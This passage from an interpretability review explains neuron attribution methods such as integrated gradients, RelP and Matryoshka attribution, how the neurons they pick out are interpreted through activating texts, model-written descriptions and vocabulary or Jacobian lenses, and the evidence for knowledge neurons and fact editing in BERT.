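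If only one neuron's activation changes, the exact integral equals the ablation score, because adding up the slopes along a curve gives the difference in height between its ends. Integrated gradients would then be a slower way to get the same number. The method saves work when many neurons' activations change together, since the same few runs score all of them. Changing them together also gives different scores from ablating each neuron alone when neurons are redundant.

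Suppose the output is min(1, a + b), where a and b are the activations of two neurons and both equal 1. Either neuron is enough to produce the full output. Ablating either one alone leaves the output at 1, so both score 0. Integrating the gradient over a alone while b stays at 1 also gives 0, because the output stays at 1 along the whole path. If both activations rise together from 0 to 1, the output rises until they reach 0.5 and then stays flat. The gradient for each neuron is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which is how much the output drops when both neurons are ablated.

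But two scores of 0.5 aren't enough to tell that the neurons are redundant. If the output were (a + b)/2, each neuron would also score 0.5, but ablating one would lower the output by 0.5 instead of leaving it unchanged. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that the method does not address interactions between inputs. Finding these interactions requires ablating neurons in combination, and *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that a complete account of n components would take 2ⁿ runs.

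Researchers also differ over which values to move along the path. The original method applied only to a network's inputs. One adaptation to neurons moves the activations themselves, as in the formula above. Another, called conductance, moves the input embeddings from the contrasting prompt to the actual one. At each step, it multiplies the gradient by the change in the neuron's activation, then sums the products over all steps. A common shortcut averages the gradients first and multiplies the average by the total change in activation. The two methods can give different results. If the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, while the activation rises from 0 to 2 only on the second half, conductance gives 0 and the shortcut gives 1. Arora, Acharya and colleagues found that the two methods agree closely on a standard benchmark.

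All versions calculate gradients at artificial points, such as the midpoint between the embeddings of "England" and "Ireland". No word has that embedding, and the model's behaviour there may have little to do with how it handles either word.

### RelP

RelP (relevance patching) uses only the actual run and a single backward pass. It multiplies activation by gradient, but changes the rules for computing the gradient. The forward run stays the same, while the backward pass treats certain quantities as constants, fixed at their values on this prompt. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took these rules from an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. Arora and colleagues developed the same method at about the same time and were the first to apply it to individual neurons.

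The first constant is the size by which normalisation divides the stream. With ordinary gradients, the scores (gradient times activation) sum to zero over the stream however large the output is, because scaling the whole stream up by 1% leaves the normalised stream unchanged. If the size is held constant, normalisation multiplies the stream by a fixed number, and the scores sum to the output.

The second constant RelP fixes is the sigmoid inside the activation function, Swish(z) = z × sigmoid(z). At z = 2, the function's value is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. Its slope there is 1.09, so the ordinary calculation gives 2 × 1.09 = 2.18, which is more than the whole output. With the sigmoid fixed at 0.88, the slope is also 0.88, and the score is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, equal to the output.

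The third is the attention weights. When these are fixed, credit passes back through what a head copied from an earlier position, but not through whatever made the head attend to that position.

Gated neurons need one more rule, because they multiply two readings of the stream. Suppose the readings are 2 and 3, so the product is 6. The gradient with respect to each reading is the other reading, so the scores are 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6. They add up to 12, twice the output. The half rule divides each gradient by two, so each reading gets 3 and the total is 6. Without this rule, credit would double at every gated layer, and a path through ten of them would get 1,024 times the credit it should.

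With these changes, the total credit stays exactly the same as it is passed back through each layer. Arora and colleagues prove this for the kind of gated architecture that Llama uses. The total at each depth covers everything that carries information past that point, including the part of the residual stream that bypasses the layer's neurons, so the neurons' scores alone need not sum to the answer's logit. The sums are exact only for a baseline of zero, because the constants come from the actual prompt and would be different for a contrasting one.

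RelP had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects on the test where ordinary gradients had a correlation of 0.006. It also did better than ordinary gradients in the seven other models that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tried, although the improvement was smaller for attention layers. But the two methods did equally well when Arora and colleagues used them to score the connections between whole attention heads and feedforward layers in Llama 3.1. This test was part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a set of tasks for comparing attribution methods. Both methods had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for a random ranking, where error is how far the selected circuits departed from the full model's behaviour.

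Because RelP treats certain quantities as constants, it also gives neurons no credit for changing them. Like direct logit attribution, it misses the effect of entropy neurons, which act by changing the size of the stream. It also misses a neuron's influence on where later heads attend. A related method, AttnLRP, lets credit flow through the attention weights, using the half rule there too. RelP doesn't solve the redundancy problem either. For example, min(1, a + b) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). When activations a and b are both 1, the ReLU is off, so RelP gives both neurons 0.

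The table shows what it takes to score every neuron on one prompt against one contrasting prompt.

| Method | Score | Forward passes | Backward passes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | m(a) − m(a′) | 2, plus 1 per neuron | 0 | Redundant neurons score near zero |
| Gradient times activation | (a − a′) × gradient | 2 | 1 | Wrong wherever the output does not change at a constant rate |
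| Integrated gradients, n points | (a − a′) × average gradient | about n | n | Artificial points on the path; scores depend on what moves together |
| RelP | (a − a′) × gradient with constants | 2 | 1 | No credit for effects through the constants |

### Later layers that compensate

Researchers usually judge gradient methods by how well they predict the results of ablation, but ablation is itself imperfect because later layers can respond to the removal. McGrath and colleagues ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers after it. At middle depths, later layers restored about 70% of the logit that the ablation removed.

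They found two mechanisms. In the first, which they call the Hydra effect, a later attention layer supports the answer more strongly once an earlier one is removed, like the backup neuron in the toy layer above. In the second, late feedforward layers that normally suppress the most likely token suppress it less when support for that token falls.

With the backup neuron in place, ablating neuron A lowered the output by only 1, even though A's full contribution of 3 had reached it. The drop would also be 1 if there were no backup and a later layer always removed two-thirds of A's contribution, but then 1 would be A's true net effect. The ablation score is the same in both cases, so McGrath and colleagues warn against calling a component unimportant just because ablating it changes little.

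They ablated whole layers and used only factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on a million tokens of ordinary text and found that compensation was partial on average but varied widely. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. They estimate that normalisation alone may account for 30% of the compensation. Another part came from a small number of feedforward neurons that normally erase some of what the head writes, and these neurons differed from prompt to prompt. Because compensation varies so much, no fixed correction factor would make ablation scores accurate.

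Layers also partly cancel each other's contributions when nothing has been removed from the model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the direction of each layer's contribution with the next layer's. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers partly opposed each other, most strongly in the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. When they varied the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

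Some of what a neuron writes may therefore last for only one layer. A direct score counts all of it, while a method that follows gradients through the next layer should subtract most of the reversed part, since the correction is roughly proportional. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so early studies of GPT-2 may overstate how well direct scores work in newer models.

### Faithfulness and completeness

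Because single scores are hard to verify, researchers usually test the highest-scoring neurons as a group, or circuit. They ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. Then they ablate the circuit itself and see whether the behaviour disappears. Arora and colleagues define the two measures as

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

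completeness = (m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the output with every neuron ablated. Suppose the logit gap between the right and wrong answers is 4.0 in the full model and 0.5 with everything ablated. If it is 3.65 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3.15/3.5 = 0.9. If it is 1.2 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. A perfect circuit would score 1 and 0, so despite its name, completeness should be low. Work on integrated gradients uses the same word for something else, namely that the scores add up to the output.

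The redundant pair shows why faithfulness and completeness are both needed. Neuron a alone produces the full output of 1, so it is a perfectly faithful circuit. But ablating a leaves b, which also produces 1, so the circuit's completeness is 1, the worst possible value.

Both measures have the same problems as ablation, on a larger scale. Keeping a few hundred neurons means replacing hundreds of thousands of others at once, which puts the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces. Repeating the test with a different replacement value is a partial safeguard. When Arora and colleagues used zero instead of the average in their subject-verb tests, RelP still outperformed integrated gradients.

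The selected neurons may also fit peculiarities of the prompts used to select them. Arora and colleagues therefore tested the neurons on 40 sentence pairs per task that they had not used for selection. This guards against choosing neurons that matter only for particular sentences, but the new pairs followed the same templates, so the test doesn't show that the circuit works on differently worded text.

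### Explanations from untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods should also face a stricter control, in which they are tested on a network with random weights that has learned nothing. The title compares such a network to the dead salmon in a 2009 study. Researchers put the salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures.

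The paper's demonstration uses a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an early language model, and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, at the usual threshold of statistical significance. A simple classifier trained on the activations also did better than chance. The correlations are weak and would probably not remain significant after correcting for the number of directions tested, so they are easy to deal with. Results that are well above chance but no better than a random network would give are harder to deal with.

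Researchers can check an attribution result by running the same analysis on randomised copies of the model, which needs no retraining, and testing whether the trained model's result stands out. With twenty copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, so a result can be below the usual 5% threshold. Other controls randomise a single block, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained version of the model, each to test a different alternative explanation.

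The demonstration concerns correlations and classifiers, but the argument also applies to neuron attribution. An untrained model also gives "Dublin" some probability, and some of its neurons raise that probability more than others. Zeroing the highest-scoring neurons should lower it more than zeroing random ones. This comparison can therefore show that a score tracks neurons' effects on an output, but not that the neurons have learned anything about Ireland. It would be more informative to test whether the trained model needs fewer neurons than its randomised copies, or relies more consistently on the same ones when the question changes.

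A random control doesn't help when several explanations fit the trained model equally well. With the redundant pair, "neuron a produces the output" and "neuron b produces the output" are both perfectly faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers this the more serious problem. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, along with the uncertainty, and using more targeted interventions to narrow them down.

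### Learning the ranking

In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues published a method that learns attribution scores by training. Matryoshka attribution gives each neuron at each token position a score s, which starts at zero. Every training step picks a random number k of neurons to keep and calculates a weight for each one:

αᵢ = sigmoid(sᵢ + c)

The constant c makes the weights add up to k. The neuron's activation then becomes a mixture:

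αᵢ × (activation computed in this run) + (1 − αᵢ) × (activation on the contrasting prompt)

Training adjusts the scores so that the model favours the right answer as strongly as possible. Because the circuit size k keeps changing, a single ranking has to work for both small and large circuits. Each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

The method is closely related to integrated gradients. After one step of plain gradient descent, its expected ranking of neurons matches that of a version of integrated gradients that gives most weight to the middle of the path. Later steps go beyond this by measuring each neuron's effect when low-ranked neurons have already been largely replaced.

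Arora, Acharya and colleagues compared methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using tasks from MIB and additional ones on subject-verb agreement and arithmetic. For neurons, they trained Matryoshka attribution for 5,000 steps and ran integrated gradients with a matching budget of ten backward passes on each of 500 examples. Their first measure, which MIB calls CPR, is the average faithfulness over circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the neurons. Matryoshka attribution had the highest CPR of all the methods. The second measure, compactness, is the share of prompts on which the right answer still beats the contrasting one, averaged with more weight on small circuits. On compactness, Matryoshka attribution was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the kind of unit. A version that more often picked small values of k beat integrated gradients on compactness but had a somewhat lower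 CPR than the standard version.

The CPR result is less impressive than it looks. A random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness has to rise to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. Matryoshka attribution averaged 5.6 on MIB's official leaderboard when it ranked connections between whole heads and layers, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Such high scores mean the circuits give the right answer a much larger advantage than the full model does, presumably because they leave out components that work against it. Matryoshka attribution trains for this advantage, so it should do well on CPR. Compactness comes closer to testing whether a small set of neurons reproduces the model's choice, and Matryoshka attribution's lead on that measure is small or absent.

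The neuron comparison also includes AttnLRP but not RelP, so it doesn't settle whether RelP or Matryoshka attribution is better for neurons. RelP can score neurons on a single prompt with one backward pass, and its scores are in units of the output. Matryoshka attribution takes thousands of passes to rank neurons for a whole task, and its scores give only a ranking. Adding the same number to every score leaves that ranking unchanged, so the scores don't measure how much of a logit any neuron supplied.

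Arora, Acharya and colleagues compared how attribution methods rank whole components. Matryoshka attribution and the weaker gradient methods produced largely similar rankings for attention heads but different ones for feedforward blocks, which contain the neurons that most attribution studies try to score.

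## How does one find out what an attributed neuron has learned?

Attribution produces a list of neurons identified only by number, such as neuron 2760 in layer 28. Researchers infer what a neuron has learned from the texts that activate it and from the tokens its output vector promotes. A neuron's input weights and output vector are separate parameters, so the two interpretations need not match, and only one of them may be clear.

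### Texts on which a neuron fires

In their study of feedforward layers as key-value memories, Geva and colleagues had people label the texts that most activate a neuron. The model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each and was trained on WikiText-103, about 100 million words of Wikipedia text. The researchers picked ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in all. From every training sentence they took the first word, the first two words, and so on up to the full sentence, and they recorded each neuron's activation at the end of every fragment. Graduate students in language processing then read the 25 fragments with the highest activations for each neuron and noted any pattern that at least three of them shared.

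The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 per neuron on average. Between 65% and 80% of the fragments fitted at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were in the wording, often a shared last word. One neuron in layer 1 fired on fragments ending in "substitutes", whether they were about art, the German military or sport. From layer 10 upwards, more patterns were topics or meanings. A neuron in layer 16 fired on fragments about television shows that had no obvious wording in common. Some neurons combined wording and topic, such as one in layer 6 that fired on military texts ending in "base" or "bases".

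Geva and colleagues also ran a second test that needed no human judgement. They took 1,600 neurons and the top 50 fragments for each, deleted one word from each fragment, and measured how much the activation changed. Deleting the last word changed the activation more than deleting the first, but deleting the last word had less effect in the upper layers. This fits the students' labels, since a neuron that responds to a topic need not depend on any particular word.

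The finding that every neuron has a pattern is weaker than it sounds. A pattern had to appear in only three of a neuron's 25 fragments, only one student labelled each neuron, and there was no comparison with random directions. The students also saw only the 25 fragments that activated each neuron most strongly, which is a tiny share of what it responds to. Geva and colleagues found that a typical fragment activates between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, so an average neuron fires on at least ten million of the training fragments.

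### How the choice of texts changes the answer

The texts that most activate a neuron also depend on which texts one searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT and looked at the ten sentences from each source that most activated a given unit. For unit 221, the top sentences from a set of questions on the website Quora were about what songs mean. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages were about events on particular dates, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium, and those from novels were about people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Someone who searched only one source would have found a clear but misleading pattern.

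Other units behaved like unit 221. Two annotators independently looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets selected using individual units, compared with 14% of random sets. But the patterns changed with the source of the sentences, and each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to two causes. First, the four sources occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region in each source. Second, neighbouring sentences in that space tend to be similar, so the top sentences from any region will probably have something in common. Neither cause requires the unit to represent anything. Random directions showed patterns in 82% of the sets, as often as single units did.

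The comparison with random directions does not directly apply to feedforward neurons. The paper uses "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of BERT's final-layer output at the marker that opens each sentence. No nonlinear function acts on these coordinates individually, so there was little reason to expect them to be more meaningful than other directions. The problem with the choice of texts does apply to feedforward neurons, because the results of any search for top activations depend on the texts searched. Shone and Dunlap list this problem among the reasons interpretability researchers moved away from neurons.

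Some meanings did hold across sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation rose. Within a single source, 23–30% of word-unit pairs showed such a trend. About 6% showed the same trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, roughly twice the share expected if the two sources were unrelated.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next token are less prone to the illusion, because their effect should be the same whatever the text is about. It also uses texts from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and the top texts for each neuron it examined came from at least two of those datasets. It acknowledges that a neuron could still activate most strongly in only one kind of text.

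### Descriptions written by language models

People can label 160 neurons but not several hundred thousand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the task to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and applied it to all 307,200 feedforward neurons of GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure:

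1. Run 50,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show excerpts with their activations to GPT-4, which writes a short description of what the neuron fires on.
3. Give the description and other excerpts, without activations, to a second copy of GPT-4, called the simulator. It predicts the activation at every token.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

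A description scores 1 if it predicts the neuron's activations perfectly and 0 if it doesn't help predict them. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, and a correlation of that size accounts for only about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Scores were even lower in deeper layers and in larger models. The drop with depth fits the labels that Geva and colleagues collected, since a neuron that fires on one word is easier to describe than one that fires on a topic. OpenAI, which published the work, found just over 1,000 neurons that scored at least 0.8, about one in 300, and said that most of these were not very interesting.

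The score can also be too high. Suppose a neuron fires only on "dog", and its description is "words for animals". On the text "The dog slept", the simulator predicts a high activation at "dog" and nowhere else, and the correlation is 1. On "The dog and the cat slept", it wrongly predicts a second peak at "cat", and the correlation falls to 0.63. If the neuron fires strongly on most of the test excerpts, few of them will include other animals, and the description's excessive breadth will lower its score only slightly. Bills and colleagues noticed during the project that many descriptions were too broad.

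Bills and colleagues also devised a stricter score, which replaces the neuron's activations in the running model with the simulator's predictions:

score = 1 − (change in the model's output with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

Here a score of 1 means that the model behaves as if nothing had been replaced, and 0 means that the description is no better than always using the average. Because this method takes many more runs, they used it mainly to check that the correlation was a reasonable substitute.

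*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same descriptions more strictly. It treated each description as a claim that the neuron fires on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others, and counted exceptions of either kind as errors. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates. When the paper intervened on the neurons, it found little evidence that they played the causal role the descriptions implied.

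In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues published descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They made the work much cheaper by training an eight-billion-parameter model to write the descriptions instead of using a large general model. On automated metrics, its descriptions scored about as high as a human expert's, whereas GPT-4 had done worse than people in the earlier study. These metrics still measure how well a description predicts a neuron's activations, not how the neuron affects the output.

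One sentence may be too little to describe a neuron that responds to several things. *NeuronScope* (2026) attributes vague generalisations that miss specific activation patterns to forcing a single description on each neuron. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* instead splits a neuron's gate weights into several directions and describes each separately. For any text on which the neuron fires, one can then find the direction that best matches the residual stream and use its description.

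Another way to test a description is to write new texts that fit it and see whether the neuron fires on them. Atkinson and Feucht describe one such method, SASC ("summarize and score"). Its developers tried it on artificial units whose correct descriptions they knew, and it recovered 88% of them. When they restricted the texts it worked from, or added a lot of noise to the units, it recovered about 67%. So a poor choice of texts makes descriptions noticeably worse, even for units built to have one clear meaning. Tigges and colleagues also test neuron descriptions on newly written inputs, among other evaluations.

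### Tokens that a neuron promotes

Reading the output side takes no texts at all. One can apply vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens, to a neuron's output vector v alone:

score of token j = v · tⱼ

Here tⱼ is the row of the output matrix for token j. One then sorts the tokens by score and reads the top of the list. A positive activation scales all the scores equally and keeps their order, but a negative one reverses it. Gated neurons can have activations of either sign, so one has to read both ends of the list.

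*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such lists are meaningful. The study sampled ten output vectors from every layer of two models, the 16-layer Wikipedia model from the earlier study and the 12-layer version of GPT-2. Graduate students read the top 30 tokens for each vector and marked any pattern that covered at least four of them. They did the same for random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

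| Share of top tokens that fit a pattern | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of single neurons | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Output of a whole feedforward layer, leaving out function words and punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

One vector's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". Another's consisted of "which", "whose", "whom" and similar words. In GPT-2, an average of about 11 of the 30 tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 5 for a random vector. The gap is wider for patterns of meaning alone, which covered 24.9% of the tokens for real vectors and 4% for random ones. In the Wikipedia model, the only patterns in the random vectors' lists were groups of names, which make up much of that model's vocabulary.

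Geva and colleagues think these figures are underestimates because the task was hard. Each list took 8.5 minutes on average, many tokens were fragments of words, and some patterns, such as villages in Europe near rivers, required specialist knowledge. The last row of the table is a reason to look at neurons separately, because a layer's total output was less readable by this measure than a random vector, although it is a sum of vectors that are individually much clearer.

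Geva and colleagues also asked whether neurons determine a prediction mainly by raising the predicted token's score or by lowering the scores of other tokens. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they took the ten largest contributions in each layer, measured by activation times vector length. When a layer moved the final prediction into first place, these neurons gave that token an average score of 1.3. When a layer displaced the top token, they gave it an average score of 0.1, close to neutral, so it lost first place because the neurons raised other tokens more. For GPT-2, then, the tokens at the top of a neuron's list matter more than those at the bottom. To check that the readings correspond to real effects, they increased the weight of ten vectors chosen to steer the model away from toxic language, and GPT-2's output became almost 50% less toxic.

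### Why vocabulary projection fails in early layers

A readable list can still be wrong about what the neuron does. In their earlier study of the Wikipedia model, Geva and colleagues compared the top token of each neuron's list with the word that came next in the fragment that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never agreed. From layer 11, the agreement rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from picking a word at random from a vocabulary of 267,744.

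Agreement was better for the neurons with the most sharply peaked lists. Of the 100 neurons with the most peaked lists in the model, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top token was the next token in at least one of the 50 fragments that activated the neuron most. One neuron in layer 15 promotes "each", and "each" was the next word in 68% of its top fragments, including "But when bees and wasps resemble". A neuron in layer 12 promotes "jail", which was the next word in 4% of its top fragments.

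Geva and colleagues suggest that this happens because early layers do not use the same coordinates as the output matrix. Vocabulary projection, like direct logit attribution, applies the output matrix directly to a neuron's output vector, so it leaves out everything that later layers add in response to that vector. For a query neuron, which works by activating later neurons, these additions can account for nearly all of its effect.

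This also helps reconcile the two studies. In 2022, the students found patterns in every layer, including the first ones. But they judged whether the tokens on a list belonged together, and tokens can belong together even if the model never uses the vector to promote them.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, a paper from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a version of vocabulary projection that takes the later layers into account. A Jacobian is a table of gradients. In this case, it records how much each coordinate of the final residual stream changes when one slightly changes each coordinate of the stream at layer ℓ. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the average of this table over many contexts:

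J_ℓ = average of ∂(final stream at position t′) / ∂(stream at layer ℓ, position t)

The average runs over 1,000 prompts, all positions t in them, and for each t, the same position and all later ones. To read an output vector v written in layer ℓ, one first multiplies it by this matrix and then projects it:

score of token j = (J_ℓ v) · tⱼ

If the later layers never responded to v, J_ℓ would leave v unchanged at its own position, and the score would be the same as in ordinary vocabulary projection.

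In the toy model, the three coordinates of the final stream are the logits of Dublin, London and Cork. Suppose a neuron in an early layer has the output vector (0, 0, 1). Vocabulary projection labels it a neuron for Cork. But if the later layers add (2, 0, −1) on average for each unit of this vector, the final vector is (2, 0, 0), and the J-lens correctly labels it a neuron for Dublin.

The J-lens uses the same kind of gradients as attribution but averages them over contexts. A gradient on one prompt reflects both a vector's general effect on the model's output and the particular way the model uses the vector in that prompt. Averaging keeps mostly the general effect, which is more relevant to a neuron's meaning. However, opposite effects can cancel. If a vector raises Dublin by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the J-lens gives it a score of zero for Dublin.

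Including later positions lets the lens pick up words the model may use later, not only the next one. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, although neither word was in the prompt or the reply. In the last few layers, the readings switch to the next token.

The correction is only partial. In roughly the first third of a model's layers, J-lens readings are still noisy and mostly uninterpretable. A table of gradients describes small changes, so it will be less accurate where later layers are strongly nonlinear. The lens also has only one direction for each vocabulary token, so it has no direct reading for a concept that takes several tokens to write.

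### A neuron whose two sides disagree

The "John" neuron from the first section is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds the name "John" on prompts about both a password cracker and the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap read its output vector with the J-lens.

When the neuron's gate is open, its second reading of the stream is always negative, and so is its activation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its output vector has a score of −0.5 for "John" and that its activation is −4. The neuron then adds (−4) × (−0.5) = 2 to the logit of "John". The top of the output vector's token list would not show this, because "John" is at the other end. The reversed vector is the one that matters, because the neuron adds its output vector with the sign flipped.

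The automated description that leaves out "John" comes from the database by Choi and colleagues. The omission is not necessarily a fault, because a description is meant to summarise the texts on which the neuron fires, and passages about password cracking and the New Testament have little in common. Shone and Dunlap chose this neuron as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the two sides differ.

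A neuron's effect on the output can also be harder to identify than what activates it. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. Its activating texts would be easy to describe, but they would be the same whether the neuron was preparing the model to capitalise the next word or counting sentences. If it was preparing for a capital letter, vocabulary projection might show a list of capitalised words. If it was counting sentences, its effect would depend on later layers that use the count, and it may not consistently promote any set of tokens.

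One remedy is to give the model that writes the description both kinds of evidence. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried prompting the model to work through several steps before writing its description, including listing the tokens the neuron boosts. But both kinds of evidence centre on the token at which the neuron fires. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that beyond the first three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were increasingly insufficient to explain why a neuron had fired.

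## What is the evidence that facts are stored in feedforward neurons?

The evidence that facts are stored in feedforward neurons comes mainly from three studies from 2021 to 2023. One scored individual neurons in BERT. The other two intervened on whole layers of GPT models, so they provide evidence about feedforward layers more than about individual neurons.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "knowledge neuron". They studied BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each and fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. They treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Ireland, capital and Dublin, and tested each fact with prompts like "The capital of Ireland is ___".

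The prompts came from ParaRel, a collection of expert-written templates that word each relation in several ways. Dai and colleagues dropped relations with fewer than four templates. That left 34 relations with an average of 8.63 templates each, and 27,738 facts, which together gave 253,448 prompts. They then found the neurons for each fact in three steps:

1. For each prompt, score the feedforward neurons at the position of the blank by integrated gradients, in 20 steps from zero to the actual activation. The output is the probability of the right answer.
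2. Keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score on that prompt.
3. Compare the lists for all prompts about the same fact, and keep the neurons that appear on more than a certain share of them.

The last step should remove neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words, since grammar and wording change from template to template. The required share of templates started at 70%. For each relation, Dai and colleagues raised or lowered it in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons was between two and five. The overall average was 4.13 neurons per fact, most of them in the top layers. The procedure largely fixed this number in advance, so it isn't evidence that BERT needs only about four neurons for a fact.

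The formula in the paper varies the activation of one neuron at a time. With nine prompts per fact, that would take about 6.6 million gradients, but the search took only 13.3 seconds on average. The program presumably varied many neurons together, which can give different scores from the formula when neurons are redundant.

For comparison, Dai and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with a neuron's activation as its score.

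| | Chosen by integrated gradients | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability when they are set to zero | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| Change in the answer's probability when they are doubled | +31.2% | −1.3% |

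The changes in probability are relative, so if BERT gives Dublin a probability of 50%, an average drop leaves it at about 35%. A handful of neurons out of 36,864 clearly matters, but the answer keeps most of its probability without them. Activation is also a weak baseline, because the most active neurons tend to be active on every input. Yu and Ananiadou later found that it was the worst of the eight scores they compared. The test also partly repeats the selection step, because integrated gradients, which was used to choose the neurons, already estimates how much the probability depends on each one.

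Two facts with the same relation share about 30% of their neurons. A neuron chosen for both the capital of Ireland and the capital of Finland can't by itself determine which city the model names. It may respond to the relation, or to the kind of word that fits the blank.

Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on text from the web. For each fact, they collected up to ten texts that contained both the subject and the answer, and hid the answer. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 at the blank. The average was 0.019 on texts selected only for containing the subject, with a random word hidden, and −0.018 on random texts. For neurons chosen by activation, the averages barely differed across the three groups, all falling between 2.2 and 2.5.

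The two groups also differ in the hidden word, which is always the answer, such as a city, in the first group but could be any word in the second. The neurons might therefore respond whenever a city name is expected. Comparing individual texts that hide the same word is more informative. The two neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 6.36 on "Our trip in Dublin, the capital and largest city of Ireland", but −0.30 on a text inviting the reader to enjoy Dublin, "Ireland's famed city". So these two neurons respond to something beyond an expected "Dublin", possibly the idea of a capital. However, Dai and colleagues chose such examples from the extremes of activation.

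### Updating and erasing facts in BERT

If a neuron's output vector holds the answer, replacing the answer there should change what the model predicts. Dai and colleagues sampled ten facts that BERT knew for each relation and picked a new answer of the same type for each, such as another city. They left out neurons that at least 10% of the relation's facts had in common, and edited the output vectors of the rest:

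new v = v − (embedding of the old answer) + 8 × (embedding of the new answer)

Editing about four neurons per fact changed BERT's prediction in 48.5% of cases, and in 34.4% the new answer became the top prediction. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of predictions and never produced the new answer.

They measured side effects by perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely options. On prompts with the same relation, the targeted edit raised perplexity by 8.4, less than the 10.1 from editing random neurons. On prompts with other relations, it raised perplexity by 7.2, more than the 4.3 from editing random neurons.

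The edit works often enough to show that many of these neurons are active on the prompt and can influence the answer. It is weaker evidence about what their output vectors contained beforehand, because adding a large multiple of "Paris" to the output vector of any strongly active neuron near the top of the model should make "Paris" more likely. Editing random neurons is a poor control for this, because many of them are probably almost inactive on the prompt.

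To erase a whole relation, Dai and colleagues found the 20 neurons that turned up most often among its facts and set their output vectors to zero.

| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | 120.3 → 121.6 |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 143.6 → 149.5 |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | 120.1 → 125.3 |
| Place of work | 58 → 140 | 138.0 → 151.9 |

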